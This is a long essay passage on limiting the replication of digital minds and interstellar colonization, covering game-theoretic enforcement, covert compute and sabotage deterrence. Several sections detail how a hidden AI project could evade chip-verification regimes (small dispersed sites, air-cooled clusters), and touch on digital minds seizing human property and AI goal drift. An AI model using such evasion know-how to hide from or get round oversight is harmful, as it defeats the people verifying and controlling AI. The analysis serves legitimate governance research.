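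Their argument exposes a gap in the nightwatchman plan, which applies only to probes leaving the solar system. The Sun produces about a billion times as much energy as reaches Earth, and a power that captured much of it could launch probes without following the plan's rules. Rules for colonizing other stars therefore depend on limits to growth within the solar system.

### Whether expansion can be governed at all

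The international relations scholar Daniel Deudney thinks humanity should postpone colonizing space. In *Dark Skies* (2020) he warns of wars over resources, and of wars between colonies or between colonies and Earth, in which asteroids could become weapons. He supports space science and satellites that monitor treaties, but he does not expect human institutions to become "capable enough to meet daunting solar space governance challenges".

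A world government would not reassure Deudney, because it would stop governing everyone once independent colonies existed. The threat from those colonies could then push even a democratic government on Earth towards tyranny.

Crawford (2022), in *Brightening the Skies*, replies that sovereign states on Earth already endanger one another, so humanity needs stronger institutions whether or not it settles space. Crawford, a planetary scientist, favours a federation that would deal only with shared problems and include each colony from the time it is founded, so that no colony would be an outside threat. The United States grew this way from 13 states to 50, with one civil war, and Crawford notes that none of the new states became totalitarian.

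Crawford thinks the solar system is small enough for a federation. A message takes at most about 20 minutes to reach Mars and about five hours to reach Pluto, whereas one from New Hampshire to Georgia might have taken weeks in 1787. Forethought cites the observation that past empires held together with message delays of up to about three months. By that standard, a federation could easily include every planet but not the nearest star. Beyond the solar system, it would need something like nightwatchmen.

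The American comparison is weaker on security, because no American state could double its population every month or destroy all the others with an asteroid. Crawford also concedes that humanity still lacks the sense of common identity that a federation would need.

Postponing colonization would still require enforcement. Deudney has told Crawford that he wants to wait for at least several centuries, not forever. Throughout that time, everyone able to found a colony would have to refrain, and the first to break the ban could gain the most. Crawford also fears that humanity might miss its chance to gain a foothold in space. Nightwatchmen might address some of Deudney's doubts about human enforcers, but human institutions would still have to agree on the code and prevent any launch until it was ready.

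## The view that competition should not be capped

Licensing copies, limiting growth and postponing colonization make sense only if uncontrolled competition would do more harm than the controls. Critics dispute this on two separate grounds. Hanson argues that caps do harm, because competition between cultures is what keeps societies working. Others suggest that caps are unnecessary, because a race to colonize would waste little or could take nothing from those who stayed out of it. Shulman, who made an early case that the race matters less than it seems, later joined Bostrom in arguing for copying licences.

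### Cultural drift

Hanson's case begins with human societies. In *Our Big Oops*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he credits humanity's success to natural selection among cultures. This selection requires many different cultures and enough pressure to weed out bad ones faster than cultures go wrong. Three hundred years ago there were hundreds of thousands of largely separate peasant cultures. War, famine and disease struck them often, and neighbours soon replaced any culture that adopted harmful customs.

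Since then these cultures have merged into a few hundred national ones and, among elites, into a single world culture. Cultures now rarely die out, because of wealth and peace. Activists push for large changes in customs, mostly for reasons unrelated to whether the new customs help a society last. Hanson calls the result cultural drift and compares it to driving faster on a winding road with worse eyesight and looser steering.

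Drift is a problem for norms that people cannot easily change alone, such as how many children a couple should want. A firm, by contrast, can try a new machine without anyone else's consent, and Hanson thinks innovation of that kind is at a record high. He also suspects that drift is behind over-regulation and excessive spending on education and medicine, but his main evidence is falling fertility. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, a reader's summary, quotes him as seeing in it "our main macro-world culture becoming less adaptive".

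If nothing changes, Hanson expects the world's population to fall within decades and innovation to stall. Insular religious communities such as the Amish and the Haredim (strictly Orthodox Jews), which double about every twenty years, would then take over. A community of one million that kept doubling at this rate would pass one billion after two centuries. It might also grow rich and peaceful, and its culture might then drift too.

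In another post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson describes digital minds as the most likely way to restore strong selection. If people develop them in the seventy or so years before he expects innovation to stall, their populations could grow fast enough in a competitive economy to do this, but he thinks they will probably arrive too late. A reader objects that seventy years is a long time given what AI can already do, and recent progress supports the objection.

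Hanson thinks digital minds would cure drift only if they were free to develop their own cultures. He therefore opposes keeping them servile, which he thinks looks a lot like slavery, and he opposes "strong limits on reproduction". He complains that supporters of such limits accept drift however much harm it does and trust governments to manage it. He also points out that many people accept each human generation changing its parents' culture but are horrified by the idea of giving digital descendants the same freedom.

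The diagnosis is most convincing for fertility. Births in China, for example, kept falling after the state gave up its limits. The other symptoms Hanson cites are harder to interpret, since people would probably buy more medicine and education as they got richer even in a healthy culture.

A cap on numbers would not necessarily stop selection either. Suppose one culture makes up 1 percent of a capped population and outbids others for copying permits, so that its size relative to the rest grows by 10 percent a month. After about four years it would make up half the population, even though the total never rose. Hanson's objection therefore applies less to a plain cap than to Bostrom's taxes and subsidies, which are meant to keep the most competitive minds from taking over.

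### Whether lives near subsistence are worth living

Hanson's solution would bring poverty, but he expects poverty in the long run anyway, even among biological humans. In a passage that Econlib (2009) quotes, he argues that some people will always inherit a wish for large families, while economic growth must eventually slow until the economy takes more than a century to double. He concludes that average income must then fall towards subsistence if people remain free to choose how many children they have.

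Hanson does not think this would make life bad. *If Uploads Come First* describes a contract lawyer who agrees to be copied if she thinks the copy could earn enough to find its life worth living. Lawyers who reason this way keep copying themselves until wages fall to the lowest level any of them would accept. Hanson compares them to parents who give up money and leisure to have children.

He also expects that minds that copied themselves just for the sake of it would multiply at first but lose out to those that invested for the long term. So the minds that won out would not become as poor as possible, but they would give up any "frills" that did not make them more productive.

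Hanson told Gizmodo that the wage for each job would fall to the cost of a mind's hardware, plus its share of training costs, plus whatever extra it took to get two productive minds to compete for the job. If hardware costs $100 a year and 10,000 copies share $1 million of training, each copy must earn back $100 for its training. Over a ten-year career, that adds $10 a year, so each copy could work for about $110 a year.

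Hanson's book *The Age of Em* describes a society of such minds, which spend most of their time working. In passages that the economist Bryan Caplan quotes in a 2016 Econlib review, Hanson argues that their poverty would be milder than ours. They need not suffer hunger, exhaustion or sickness, and they could have excellent entertainment and a comfortable retirement. They would not feel the shame of low status, because most others around them would be equally poor. Almost all animals, and almost all humans until a few centuries ago, have lived near subsistence.

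Caplan replies that no middle-class parent would take comfort in hearing that a child's future poverty was historically normal. He also fears that employers would use pain to motivate workers. Hanson thinks pain must be a poor motivator for skilled workers, since employers hardly ever use it today. Caplan answers that today's workers can quit, whereas Stalin's nuclear scientists could not, and fear of execution motivated them powerfully. Hanson himself warned in a 1994 essay that a mind that loses one copy to pirates might end up with millions of copies tortured into working as slaves.

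So whether these lives would be good depends heavily on whether the minds could quit and whether anyone protected them from theft. Both safeguards would require some of the inspection that Bostrom and Shulman want for licensing.

The lawyer's consent is not enough either, because each copy she makes lowers the wages of other lawyers, who never agreed to it. And even if every poor life is worth living, fewer and richer lives might be better. Suppose resources could support either a billion minds at subsistence or ten million with a hundred times as much each. If only total wellbeing counts, the billion are better as long as a poor life has more than a hundredth of a rich life's wellbeing. Someone who cares more about how well each life goes may still prefer the ten million.

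### Whether selection preserves what people value

Bostrom argues that winning a competition does not make the winner good. He imagines a plague that kills every mammal. The germs would have proved fitter, but nobody would think their victory a good thing. Assadi more cautiously allows that fitness and goodness may well go together to some extent, since the present world is largely a product of evolution and contains much that is good, but thinks it would be strange to assume that they always do.

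Hanson can answer that a lineage that dies out achieves nothing, whatever its values. This is true, but it shows only that a culture has to be fit enough to survive. The more intense the competition from its rivals, the less a culture can devote to anything else, and one purpose of a cap is to reduce that competition.

Caplan expects employers to copy the most "robot-like" people they can find, humble workaholics with hardly any personal life. Bostrom similarly worries about endless drudgery that improves "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure". He considers one reason for hope, that humour, music and art may survive as ways of showing off, like a peacock's tail. Because such displays are hard to fake, others can treat them as evidence that someone is healthy or clever.

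Bostrom gives several reasons not to count on this. Many displays in nature attract mates, but digital minds can copy themselves without mating. Inspectors might also be able to check a mind's abilities directly, much as lenders today trust bank statements more than expensive suits. And some displays are worthless in themselves, as when Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest competed by publicly destroying their own wealth.

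Play and friendship might survive uncapped competition, since minds copied from humans might need both to work well. A reader of Hanson's blog suggests a good test of what would be lost. Stone Age foragers would find most of the modern world baffling, but they would recognise families, love and beauty. They would find nothing worth caring about in a world of spotless, empty houses kept by machines that wanted only to clean.

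Humans might also lose their property. Hanson observes that short people could kill all the tall people, but they don't, partly because nobody would know which group was next. He thinks digital minds would leave humans alone for similar reasons if both lived under the same laws and traded with each other. Caplan replies that digital minds would live through millennia in one human year. If each of their generations had only a 0.5 percent chance of seizing human property, the chance of a seizure within a year would be about 40 percent.

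Caplan's figure assumes the same risk in every generation, but institutions that have lasted fifty generations may well be sturdier than new ones. He also concedes that minds selected for docility would pose no serious threat. The selection that made the workers' lives so narrow might therefore also keep humans safe.

### What a ban on expansion requires

Hanson's case against limits on expansion is about political power. In *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, a post on Overcoming Bias, he predicts that a strong world government will come to manage population, economic competition and changes in values. Independent colonies could undo this by rejecting its rules and outgrowing the home system. The government would therefore want to control colonies tightly or ban them.

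Distance makes colonies hard to control, and a single group that escaped and kept expanding could undo every earlier success. A ban therefore needs a strong central government for as long as it lasts, while rebels keep looking for ways to escape. Hanson notes that when governments consistently fail at a task, as in the war on drugs, they usually get more money and power to continue. A reader of Hanson's post points out that people escape even from North Korea, and asks what kind of tyranny could prevent every escape for ever.

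This objection is strongest against a permanent ban. If the chance of an escape were 1 in 10,000 each year, a ban would have a 95 percent chance of lasting 500 years but only a 37 percent chance of lasting 10,000. The delay of several centuries that Deudney wants might therefore be possible even if a permanent ban is not. But a government strong enough to enforce the delay might not give up its powers when it ended.

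### Locusts and Eudaimonians

Restraint might be unnecessary if those who cared about more than growth could keep up with those who cared only about growth. Shulman argued in 2012 on his blog, Reflective Disequilibrium, that they could do so in space. He imagined two neighbouring civilizations that start colonizing an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. The "Locusts" care only about expanding as fast as possible, while the "Eudaimonians" want to fill star systems with rich, happy lives.

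The Eudaimonians can expand at nearly top speed, as the Locusts do, if they wait to create happy lives until they have reached the most distant accessible galaxies. This requires only an extra instruction in each probe to change its behaviour later, so the Locusts would not necessarily take almost everything.

Shulman estimates that the instruction would add perhaps one part in a billion to a probe's data, since the probe would already carry an AI, star maps and a huge technical library. The data would be a tiny part of the probe's mass, so the instruction might slow the probe by only one part in a trillion. After ten billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light-year behind the Locusts, or about four days at near light speed. That is far less than the random delays of such a journey.

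This works only because the expansion of the universe puts everything beyond a few billion light-years out of reach. Over a trillion trillion light-years, the same handicap would put the Eudaimonians a trillion light-years behind, and the Locusts would surround them. The instruction must also survive every generation of copying, and Shulman expects error-correcting codes to make harmful mutations extremely rare.

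Hanson agreed in a comment that patient colonists could end up with a large share, but said it would take "a lot of foresight and self-control". Someone replied that programming self-control into a probe should be easier than finding a human that patient. A more pessimistic reader worried about mutations, attackers and probes that might suffer as they ran out of energy, but conceded after some discussion that this was probably too gloomy.

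Shulman's argument is persuasive about who would end up with the resources, but less reassuring about waste, because the Eudaimonians would have to burn resources for speed as the Locusts did. Shulman expects them to stop doing this well before the end, since burning the last star systems would gain them nothing. But an agreement to travel more slowly could save much of what both sides would otherwise use up before then.

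The strategy also seems riskier in a replication race on Earth. Minds that put off everything except work and copying might no longer want anything else by the time the race ended, especially if they had kept modifying themselves to work better.

### How much a race through space would waste

In *Space races*, Sandberg (2018) calculated how much of their resources colonists would use up by settling space very fast. He assumed that technology had reached its limits, nothing travels faster than light, and colonists could turn matter into energy with perfect efficiency. He also assumed that nobody can take a claimed resource by force, because its owner could destroy it first and leave the invader with a loss.

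Suppose a civilization has a mass R to spend. It makes a fraction f into probes and turns the rest into energy to launch them. The quantity γ is a moving probe's total energy divided by its energy at rest, so the launches take (γ − 1)fRc² and the energy available is (1 − f)Rc². Setting these equal gives

γ = 1/f and v = c√(1 − f²)

Faster probes also need more fuel to stop. The table applies Sandberg's formulas to 1,000 tonnes of starting mass and a journey of 100 light-years, assuming perfect engines.

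| Mass made into probes | Speed, as a share of light speed | Flight time | Payload that arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 tonnes | 44% | 229 years | 564 tonnes |
| 500 tonnes | 87% | 115 years | 134 tonnes |
| 100 tonnes | 99.5% | 100.5 years | 5 tonnes |
| 10 tonnes | 99.995% | 100.005 years | 0.05 tonnes |

Travelling at 99.5 percent of light speed instead of 87 percent saves 15 years but reduces the payload by 96 percent. In a race, both sides might choose the higher speed anyway.

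Sandberg finds that if two groups start together and can see each other's plans, the richer one takes everything. It sends probes to the same places as the poorer group and uses its extra resources to make them faster. The poorer group could concentrate on a few targets, but the richer one could do the same, so the poorer group's best hope is to surprise it.

Launching later can be better than launching first if technology is still improving. Over a billion light-years, a speed gain of one-billionth of the speed of light justifies waiting a year. Rational rivals might therefore wait until technology stopped improving, although the weaker group would be tempted to launch early in secret.

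Gathering resources on the way can also help a group arrive sooner. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group flies directly to a target 200 light-years away and arrives after 240 years. A poorer group, which would need at least about 360 years to fly there directly, first settles nearby space and uses the resources it finds to launch faster probes. It arrives after 214 years.

Even so, Sandberg expects a race to use up only a small part of what the racers win. The mass of one solar system could be enough to send thousands of tonnes of probes at 96 percent of light speed towards every star in the reachable universe. Dust and radiation damage very fast probes, which soon limits any extra speed. Sandberg's probes make a few very long jumps, so selection has much less time to work than in Hanson's 1998 model, where colonists hop between nearby stars for many generations and undergo selection at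 every step.

Two rivals that had both reached the highest possible speed could still waste a great deal, because each could improve its odds only by sending more probes and could put any amount of resources into them. Sandberg compares this to buying lottery tickets. He also warns that colonies will lose the ability to coordinate as they move apart, so bad ground rules, or none, could lead to major waste. Conflict might make colonists use resources early that would be worth up to 10³⁰ times as much in the far future. Although his model weakens the case for a speed limit, it gives more reason to agree on property rights before anyone leaves.

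### What strong defences protect

Sandberg's assumption that nobody can take a claimed resource is an extreme form of defensive advantage. As Assadi argues, a community that nobody can conquer can ignore its competitors and live as it likes. The distances and physics of space may favour defenders. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will also cut groups of galaxies off from one another.

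Until then, communities might follow Shulman's strategy of competing first and living by their values once they are safe. Assadi doubts that we can rely on this, because technology may end up favouring attackers and people may be unwilling to give up present consumption for benefits so far in the future.

Threatening to destroy one's own resources may deter an invader who wants those resources, but not one who mainly wants the owner gone. Even an invader who wants the resources may ignore the threat if they suspect that the owner would rather surrender than lose everything.

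Even perfect defences protect only what a community already holds. Suppose two communities each own one star system, with a million vacant systems within reach. If one stays at home while the other settles them all, the first keeps its system, but its share of all settled systems falls from half to about one in a million. If the communities divided the vacant systems before settling them, each could defend its share. But this would require an agreement on expansion, which defensive advantage was supposed to make unnecessary.

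### What would change people's minds

Hanson's argument about drift would be weaker if fertility recovered in rich countries without new cultures replacing the existing ones, or if innovation continued while the population fell. It would be stronger if innovation slowed along with population growth and measures such as China's childcare subsidies made little difference to fertility.

The first emulated workers would provide evidence about which kinds of lives competition favours. Bostrom and Caplan would have less reason to fear selection if the most productive workers were those with friends, hobbies and the freedom to quit. But if employers got more work out of minds that lacked these things, Hanson would have to defend a future in which workers' lives contained far less than he describes.

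In space, the value of a speed limit depends largely on how soon using more resources stops making travel faster. If dust sets a maximum speed that a civilization can reach with a small part of its resources, supporters of a speed limit should worry less about waste, though they might still want to limit the number of probes. If better shielding keeps making faster travel possible but takes ever more resources, a speed limit becomes more valuable.

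Shulman's argument also depends on AIs keeping their goals as they redesign themselves and their successors. Error-correcting codes can prevent accidental changes but not deliberate ones. If AIs kept their goals through many rounds of redesign in experiments on Earth, it would be safer to let civilizations race first and pursue their values later. If the goals kept shifting towards growth for its own sake, the case for restraining the race from the start would be much stronger.

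## Whether cheating can be caught and punished before it pays

Someone who rejects Hanson's case for free competition still has to show that a cap would hold. In the earlier example of two powers choosing between restraint and racing, a penalty was enough to keep both restrained, assuming that each would immediately notice a breach by the other and be able and willing to punish it. Those assumptions are less likely to hold when the cheater can multiply.

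### How patient the parties must be

Powers that face each other year after year have a reason for restraint that they would lack in a single encounter, because a breach can be punished later. Let C be what a power gets in a year when both keep the deal, D what it gets in a year when it cheats and the other does not, and P what it gets in each year of punishment, with D > C > P. A payoff next year counts δ times as much as the same payoff now, where δ, the discount factor, is close to 1 for a patient government and close to 0 for one that cares little about the future.

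A power that keeps the deal for ever gets C + δC + δ²C and so on, which adds up to C / (1 − δ). A power that cheats gets D once and P in every later year. Keeping the deal is at least as good if

C / (1 − δ) ≥ D + δP / (1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and solving for δ gives the standard condition for restraint:

δ ≥ (D − C) / (D − P)

The top of the fraction is the gain from a year of cheating, and the bottom is how much the payoff falls from that year to a year of punishment. In the earlier example C was 3, D was 4 and P was 2, so δ must be at least 1/2. Any government that values next year at least half as much as this one would keep the deal.

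If the other side needs n years to notice, the cheat collects D for n years and the condition becomes δⁿ ≥ (D − C) / (D − P). A delay of ten years raises the required discount factor from 0.5 to about 0.93. If inspectors instead have the same chance q of exposing the cheat each year, restraint is the better choice as long as δq / (1 − δ) ≥ (D − C) / (C − P). For a government with a discount factor of 0.95, a chance of 5.3 percent a year is enough in this example, even though inspectors would then take nineteen years on average to find the breach.

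Members have less to lose by cheating on a deal that may collapse anyway. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a post by a member of the team behind *AI 2040*, cites a colleague's estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50 percent chance of breaking down or degrading significantly in its first ten years. If a complete breakdown were that likely, with the same risk every year, inspectors would need about a 13 percent chance of catching cheating each year, which still seems achievable.

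### When cheating is hard to see

Companies that secretly agree to keep prices high have the same problem, and economists have studied their case for longer. In *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964), George Stigler pointed out that a member of such a cartel can quietly offer a customer a discount. The other members see only that they have lost a customer, which also happens by chance. They can detect cheating more easily if they have many small customers, because chance losses then tend to average out. Cheating is more tempting and harder to prove when there are only a few large orders. Stigler thought collusion would work best against public bodies that open sealed bids and publish every price, because nobody can hide a discount from the other members.

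A cap is easier to keep when the parties can check many small transactions against a known total, such as the output of the few factories that make advanced chips, and harder when a single hidden project could decide the outcome.

In *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984), Edward Green and Robert Porter modelled colluding companies that can never be sure whether one of them has cheated. Each company sees the market price but not how much the others produce, and a low price may mean either that someone cheated or that demand was weak. The companies agree that whenever the price falls below a certain level, they will all compete freely for a fixed period and then return to the deal. In equilibrium nobody cheats, but weak demand still sets off price wars from time to time. Everyone has to join in, even though they know nobody cheated, because cheating would pay if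 low prices went unpunished.

Suppose two powers with the earlier payoffs and a discount factor of 0.95 rely on an alarm that goes off in 50 percent of the years when one of them cheats and in 5 percent of the years when neither does. Racing for three years after every alarm is then enough to deter cheating, but racing for two is not. Even if neither power ever cheated, a false alarm would interrupt the deal after twenty years on average, and they would race for three years before resuming it.

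Companies can tolerate an occasional price war started by mistake, because they can return to their old prices afterwards. Powers that had doubled their number of digital minds every year for three years would have eight times as many, and would need to delete or suspend seven out of every eight to return to the old cap. If the punishment cannot be undone, the parties need an alarm that hardly ever goes off by mistake, and such an alarm will probably miss more real breaches.

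### When the cheat outgrows everyone else

So far P has been treated as fixed, but with exponential growth it depends on when punishment arrives, because a cheat that has had time to multiply may be too strong to punish. If P rises from 2 to 2.5 in the example, the required discount factor rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Once P reaches C, the cheat does as well under punishment as under the deal, so even a very patient cheat is not deterred.

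A simple calculation shows how much time the others have. Suppose a hidden project starts with a share s of the world's computing power and doubles every d months, while everyone else stands still. It draws level with the rest of the world when s × 2^(t/d) = 1 − s, which gives

t = d × log₂((1 − s) / s)

According to Alexander's essay on Plan A, the AI Futures Project expects inspectors to track down 98.5 percent of existing chips. The remaining 1.5 percent would have to double about six times to match the rest. The table gives the results for other shares and speeds.

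| Hidden share at the start | Doublings to parity | Time if it doubles every month | Every six months | Every two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.2 | 4 months | 2.1 years | 8.5 years |
| 1.5% | 6.0 | 6 months | 3 years | 12 years |
| 0.5% | 7.6 | 8 months | 3.8 years | 15 years |
| 0.1% | 10.0 | 10 months | 5 years | 20 years |

Better searching helps less than slowing the hidden project's growth. Inspectors who cut the hidden share from 1.5 percent to 0.1 percent would gain only four more doublings, while doubling d, the project's doubling time, would double the time available.

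The d in the formula is the doubling time of hidden industry, which has to build factories and power stations without anyone noticing. A digital mind can be copied in minutes, but only onto a computer that has room for it. If a hidden data centre can run 10,000 minds, the cheat can fill it in an afternoon, and then copying stops until the cheat gets more chips and electricity. The month in the third column, which Bostrom's argument about copying might suggest, is therefore the wrong doubling time to use here.

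Better software is a partial exception, since it lets a cheat run more minds on the same hardware. The cheat's share would not change if the rest of the world made the same improvements. But if each year the cheat alone halved the computing power that a mind needs, perhaps by using methods that a treaty banned, then after six years its 1.5 percent could support about as many minds as everyone else's computers.

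Growth under the treaty makes it harder for a hidden project to catch up, because the time to parity depends on the difference between the two growth rates. If the hidden project doubled every six months and the rest of the world doubled every year, parity would take six years, compared with three if the rest of the world did not grow. Forethought calculates that under Plan A the world's computing power would increase about a hundredfold from 2030 to 2033. A hidden project that began with 1.5 percent of the total and could not expand would have about 0.015 percent by 2033. However, the declared chips could themselves be used for rapid expansion if the deal breaks down.

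A cheat may also need less than parity with the whole world. Suppose two powers have declared equal amounts of computing power and one has hidden another 1.5 percent of the world's total. After the hidden amount doubled five times, the cheat would have twice as much as its rival, counting its declared and secret computers.

### How much hardware could stay hidden

The AI Futures Project's more detailed estimates are somewhat lower than 1.5 percent. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* gives a median of roughly 0.5 percent of world computing power for a competent Chinese project, and a similar but less carefully studied figure for an American one. A comment on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes an 80 percent interval of 0.1 to 1.4 percent for what China could divert without giving the United States unambiguous evidence, if China started a year before the deal. The post says members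 of the team had different intuitions and remain very uncertain.

Public records leave a larger gap. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) in *How to Catch a GPU*. They think much of the remainder could be traced too, leaving about a million chips, or 5 percent, unaccounted for. The gap would probably be smaller under a treaty, which would open customer records that outsiders cannot see, but the 5 percent figure shows how much the lower estimates depend on cooperation.

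Knowing who bought a chip does not reveal where it is. Koopmanschap and Barten measure data centres in units of Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip. A site with 10,000 of these draws about 10 megawatts and needs large water-cooled chillers, which satellites can see. A site with 1,000 can often use air-cooled equipment like other buildings'. A site with 100 fits into a 12-metre container, and millions of ordinary businesses each draw about as much power. If the owner is actively hiding the site, even 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape detection.

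*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that a state with enough chips could probably hide them in clusters of 5,000, and recommends tracking chips instead of buildings. It also notes that the work chips do per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 every year. At that rate, a site that needs 10 megawatts today could do the same work with about 90 kilowatts in ten years, if its owner could get the newest chips.

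Splitting a project into small sites creates more chances for it to be discovered. A million chips in clusters of 5,000 would fill 200 sites. If each site had an independent 2 percent chance of discovery every year, the chance that all of them would stay hidden for a year would be less than 2 percent. One discovery would not reveal the other sites, but everyone would know that a secret programme existed. As in Stigler's cartels, many small pieces of evidence can be more informative than one large one.

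The strongest reason to expect slow hidden growth is that nobody can currently build a secret factory for advanced chips. Koopmanschap and Barten describe how few companies the industry depends on. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors who watched these companies could stop a cheat from adding to its initial stock of chips. For the next few years, d may be so long that a hidden project would fall behind.

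This advantage may not last. If smaller amounts of hardware become enough to matter, Koopmanschap and Barten expect secret factories to become feasible, though these would still be easier to find than the small data centres they supplied. Digital minds running the industry might also learn to build a complete supply chain in a few years. A cap that relied on today's bottlenecks would then need another way to limit hidden growth.

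Ordinary computers are a less serious loophole, at least for training. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* cites a Plan A estimate that training one frontier model on consumer devices would take 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers. No government could secretly use that many. Copies of a trained mind are easier to spread across many machines, because they do not need to exchange data constantly. If a mind ever became small enough to run on a home computer, counting AI chips would no longer be enough to enforce a cap on copying.

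A hidden project could win with a smaller population than its rivals if it built superintelligence first. Alexander reports an estimate that a project with 1.5 percent of the chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage this way. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* puts the overall risk that a covert project overtakes the treaty's members, or comes close enough to force them to respond, at around 20 percent. It also estimates that up to 38 percent of all progress under the treaty would leak to such a project if companies had to publish their algorithms, compared with 7 percent if researchers worked in isolation. Openness about software would help the parties adjust a cap as minds became more efficient, but it would also help those who cheat.

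### Sabotage as a punishment

Detecting cheating is useful only if someone can act on it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe a strategy in which rivals sabotage any project that aims at dominance. It needs no treaty or court, and they think powerful states would follow it anyway. The sabotage could range from covert interference and cyberattacks to missile strikes on data centres.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) object in the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that such a threat might not deter anyone, because a state loses no more if rivals destroy its project than if it gives the project up. In the notation above, P then equals C, and no discount factor below 1 is high enough to deter cheating.

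Sabotage can also work by reducing D, because a power that expects rivals to wreck its project before completion expects to gain less from cheating. Suppose successful cheating is worth 4, restraint 3, and a wrecked project 2.5 because of the wasted effort. Cheating is then worse than restraint, even in the short run, if the chance of successful sabotage is above two-thirds.

*Refining MAIM* (2025) doubts that the chance would be so high. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours halting the development of advanced AI. It points out that developers can restore a damaged model from an earlier version and switch off computers before malicious software spreads. Even Stuxnet, the program that attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games that the paper's author had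 seen, the United States and China constantly sabotaged and slowed each other's AI projects but never stopped them.

An attack gains less time against something that multiplies. If a hidden stock of computers doubled every year, attackers who found and destroyed 11 percent of it would set it back by two months. They would have to find and destroy half to gain a year, and 90 percent to gain a little over three years.

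In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Khoja reply that AI projects are unusually exposed. Data centres are too large and hot to hide underground easily, most companies have weak security, and a powerful state could block the supply of hardware for months or years. A rival that tried to protect itself would have to divert resources from research, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. This is a reasonable defence of sabotage against a large, visible project, but it is less convincing for illegal copies scattered across small computers, where no single site is worth attacking.

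The critics also disagree with Hendrycks and Khoja about what should trigger sabotage. One candidate is fully automated AI research, in which large numbers of AIs design their successors. MIRI thinks that by the time such research begins, it may be too late to respond, and that states could approach it in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. A state might demand inspections under threat of sabotage, but without inspections it could not tell when to carry out the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that automated research would probably take months or years to produce superintelligence, and that a vague threat can still deter. For example, no state has tested how destructive a cyberattack on the United States would have to be to provoke a nuclear response.

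A limit on computing hardware would make a clearer trigger, and MIRI recommends setting the trigger earlier, at chip factories or large concentrations of computers. That would suit a population cap, since the hardware has to exist before the copies can run. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* raises the broader worry that states cannot see each other's progress well enough, so they might attack an innocent project or overlook a guilty one. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* is also sceptical of the comparison with nuclear deterrence, where both sides know roughly what an attack would do.

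*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) describes a more hopeful situation. It argues that a race to superintelligence could start a war, produce an AI that nobody controls, or give the people who control the AI too much power at home. A state that understood this would prefer mutual restraint even to winning, and would race only if it thought others were racing. D would then be lower than C, so the condition for restraint would hold however impatient the parties were, and they would need inspections only to reassure one another.

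This reasoning applies less well to replication. An extra million digital minds doing office work would not obviously threaten the power that owned them, and would make money from the first day. Surplus workers would also look just like licensed ones, whereas Katzke and Futerman expect verification to succeed because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI.

### Whether anyone would carry out the punishment

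Under Plan A, if either side breaches the agreement, each destroys the other's new data centres. In its essay on dry tinder, Forethought doubts that governments would do this. If the United States cheated, China could choose between a race in which both kept their computers and a punishment in which both lost them. Fear of retaliation keeps the peace under nuclear deterrence, but here it would discourage the victim from punishing the cheat.

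The victim might even end up worse off, because each country would keep a reserve in proportion to what it owned before the deal. On Forethought's figures, China would have about half as much computing power as the United States before the destruction and only a tenth as much after it. The parties would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then might make up most of the economy, since otherwise the cheat could soon rebuild. Nvidia, which designs many of the world's AI chips, has already lobbied successfully against limits on its exports, and the pressure against destroying so much would be far greater.

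Governments may also have too little time to respond. By Forethought's estimate, the extra computing power under Plan A would make an explosion in AI capability about 25 times as fast by 2033 and 600 times as fast by 2040. Progress that would once have taken a year might take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040, so a government that needed several days to confirm a breach and consult its ministers could act too late. A third major power would make the arrangement harder still. If Europe caught up, the United States could probably strike only some of its data centres and would have to rely on China to destroy the rest.

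Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems decide whether to bomb data centres, without asking anyone. This would make the threat more believable, as a treaty bot might, but it would also turn a false alarm into a catastrophe. The companies in Green and Porter's model can tolerate occasionally punishing the innocent, but countries cannot if the agreed punishment is to destroy most of their economies. A series of smaller penalties, such as losing a tenth of one's quota, would be easier to carry out and reverse, but would deter only a cheat still weak enough to care about them.

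### Copies that are willing to die

Digital minds might be better than any human government at both enforcing and breaking agreements. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, considers "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves for the group's goals. Some people already think psychological continuity is what matters in survival, so they might see being deleted and replaced by last night's copy as no worse than forgetting an evening. Others might accept deletion for a cause, as soldiers accept death.

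A superorganism could thoroughly test a mind for loyalty, save that mind and make billions of copies of it. Each copy would work for a short time before a fresh one replaced it, so none would have time to change its views. Shulman thinks such copies could be extremely reliable police, with perhaps one for every other resident. They could enforce limits on reproduction, a liberal constitution or a permanent tyranny. A superorganism might also limit its own copying without a law, because its members would not want to multiply at the group's expense.

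Two states that distrusted each other could use the same method to enforce a treaty. Each would contribute copies to joint inspection teams, which would run inside a published program that protected them from tampering. Any member could warn the world of a breach. Messages would be short and public so that nobody could hide a code in them, and the inspectors would regularly be reset to an earlier saved state, erasing any secrets they had learned. These teams could search everywhere while revealing little, like the inspector minds that Bostrom and Shulman later proposed for private computers.

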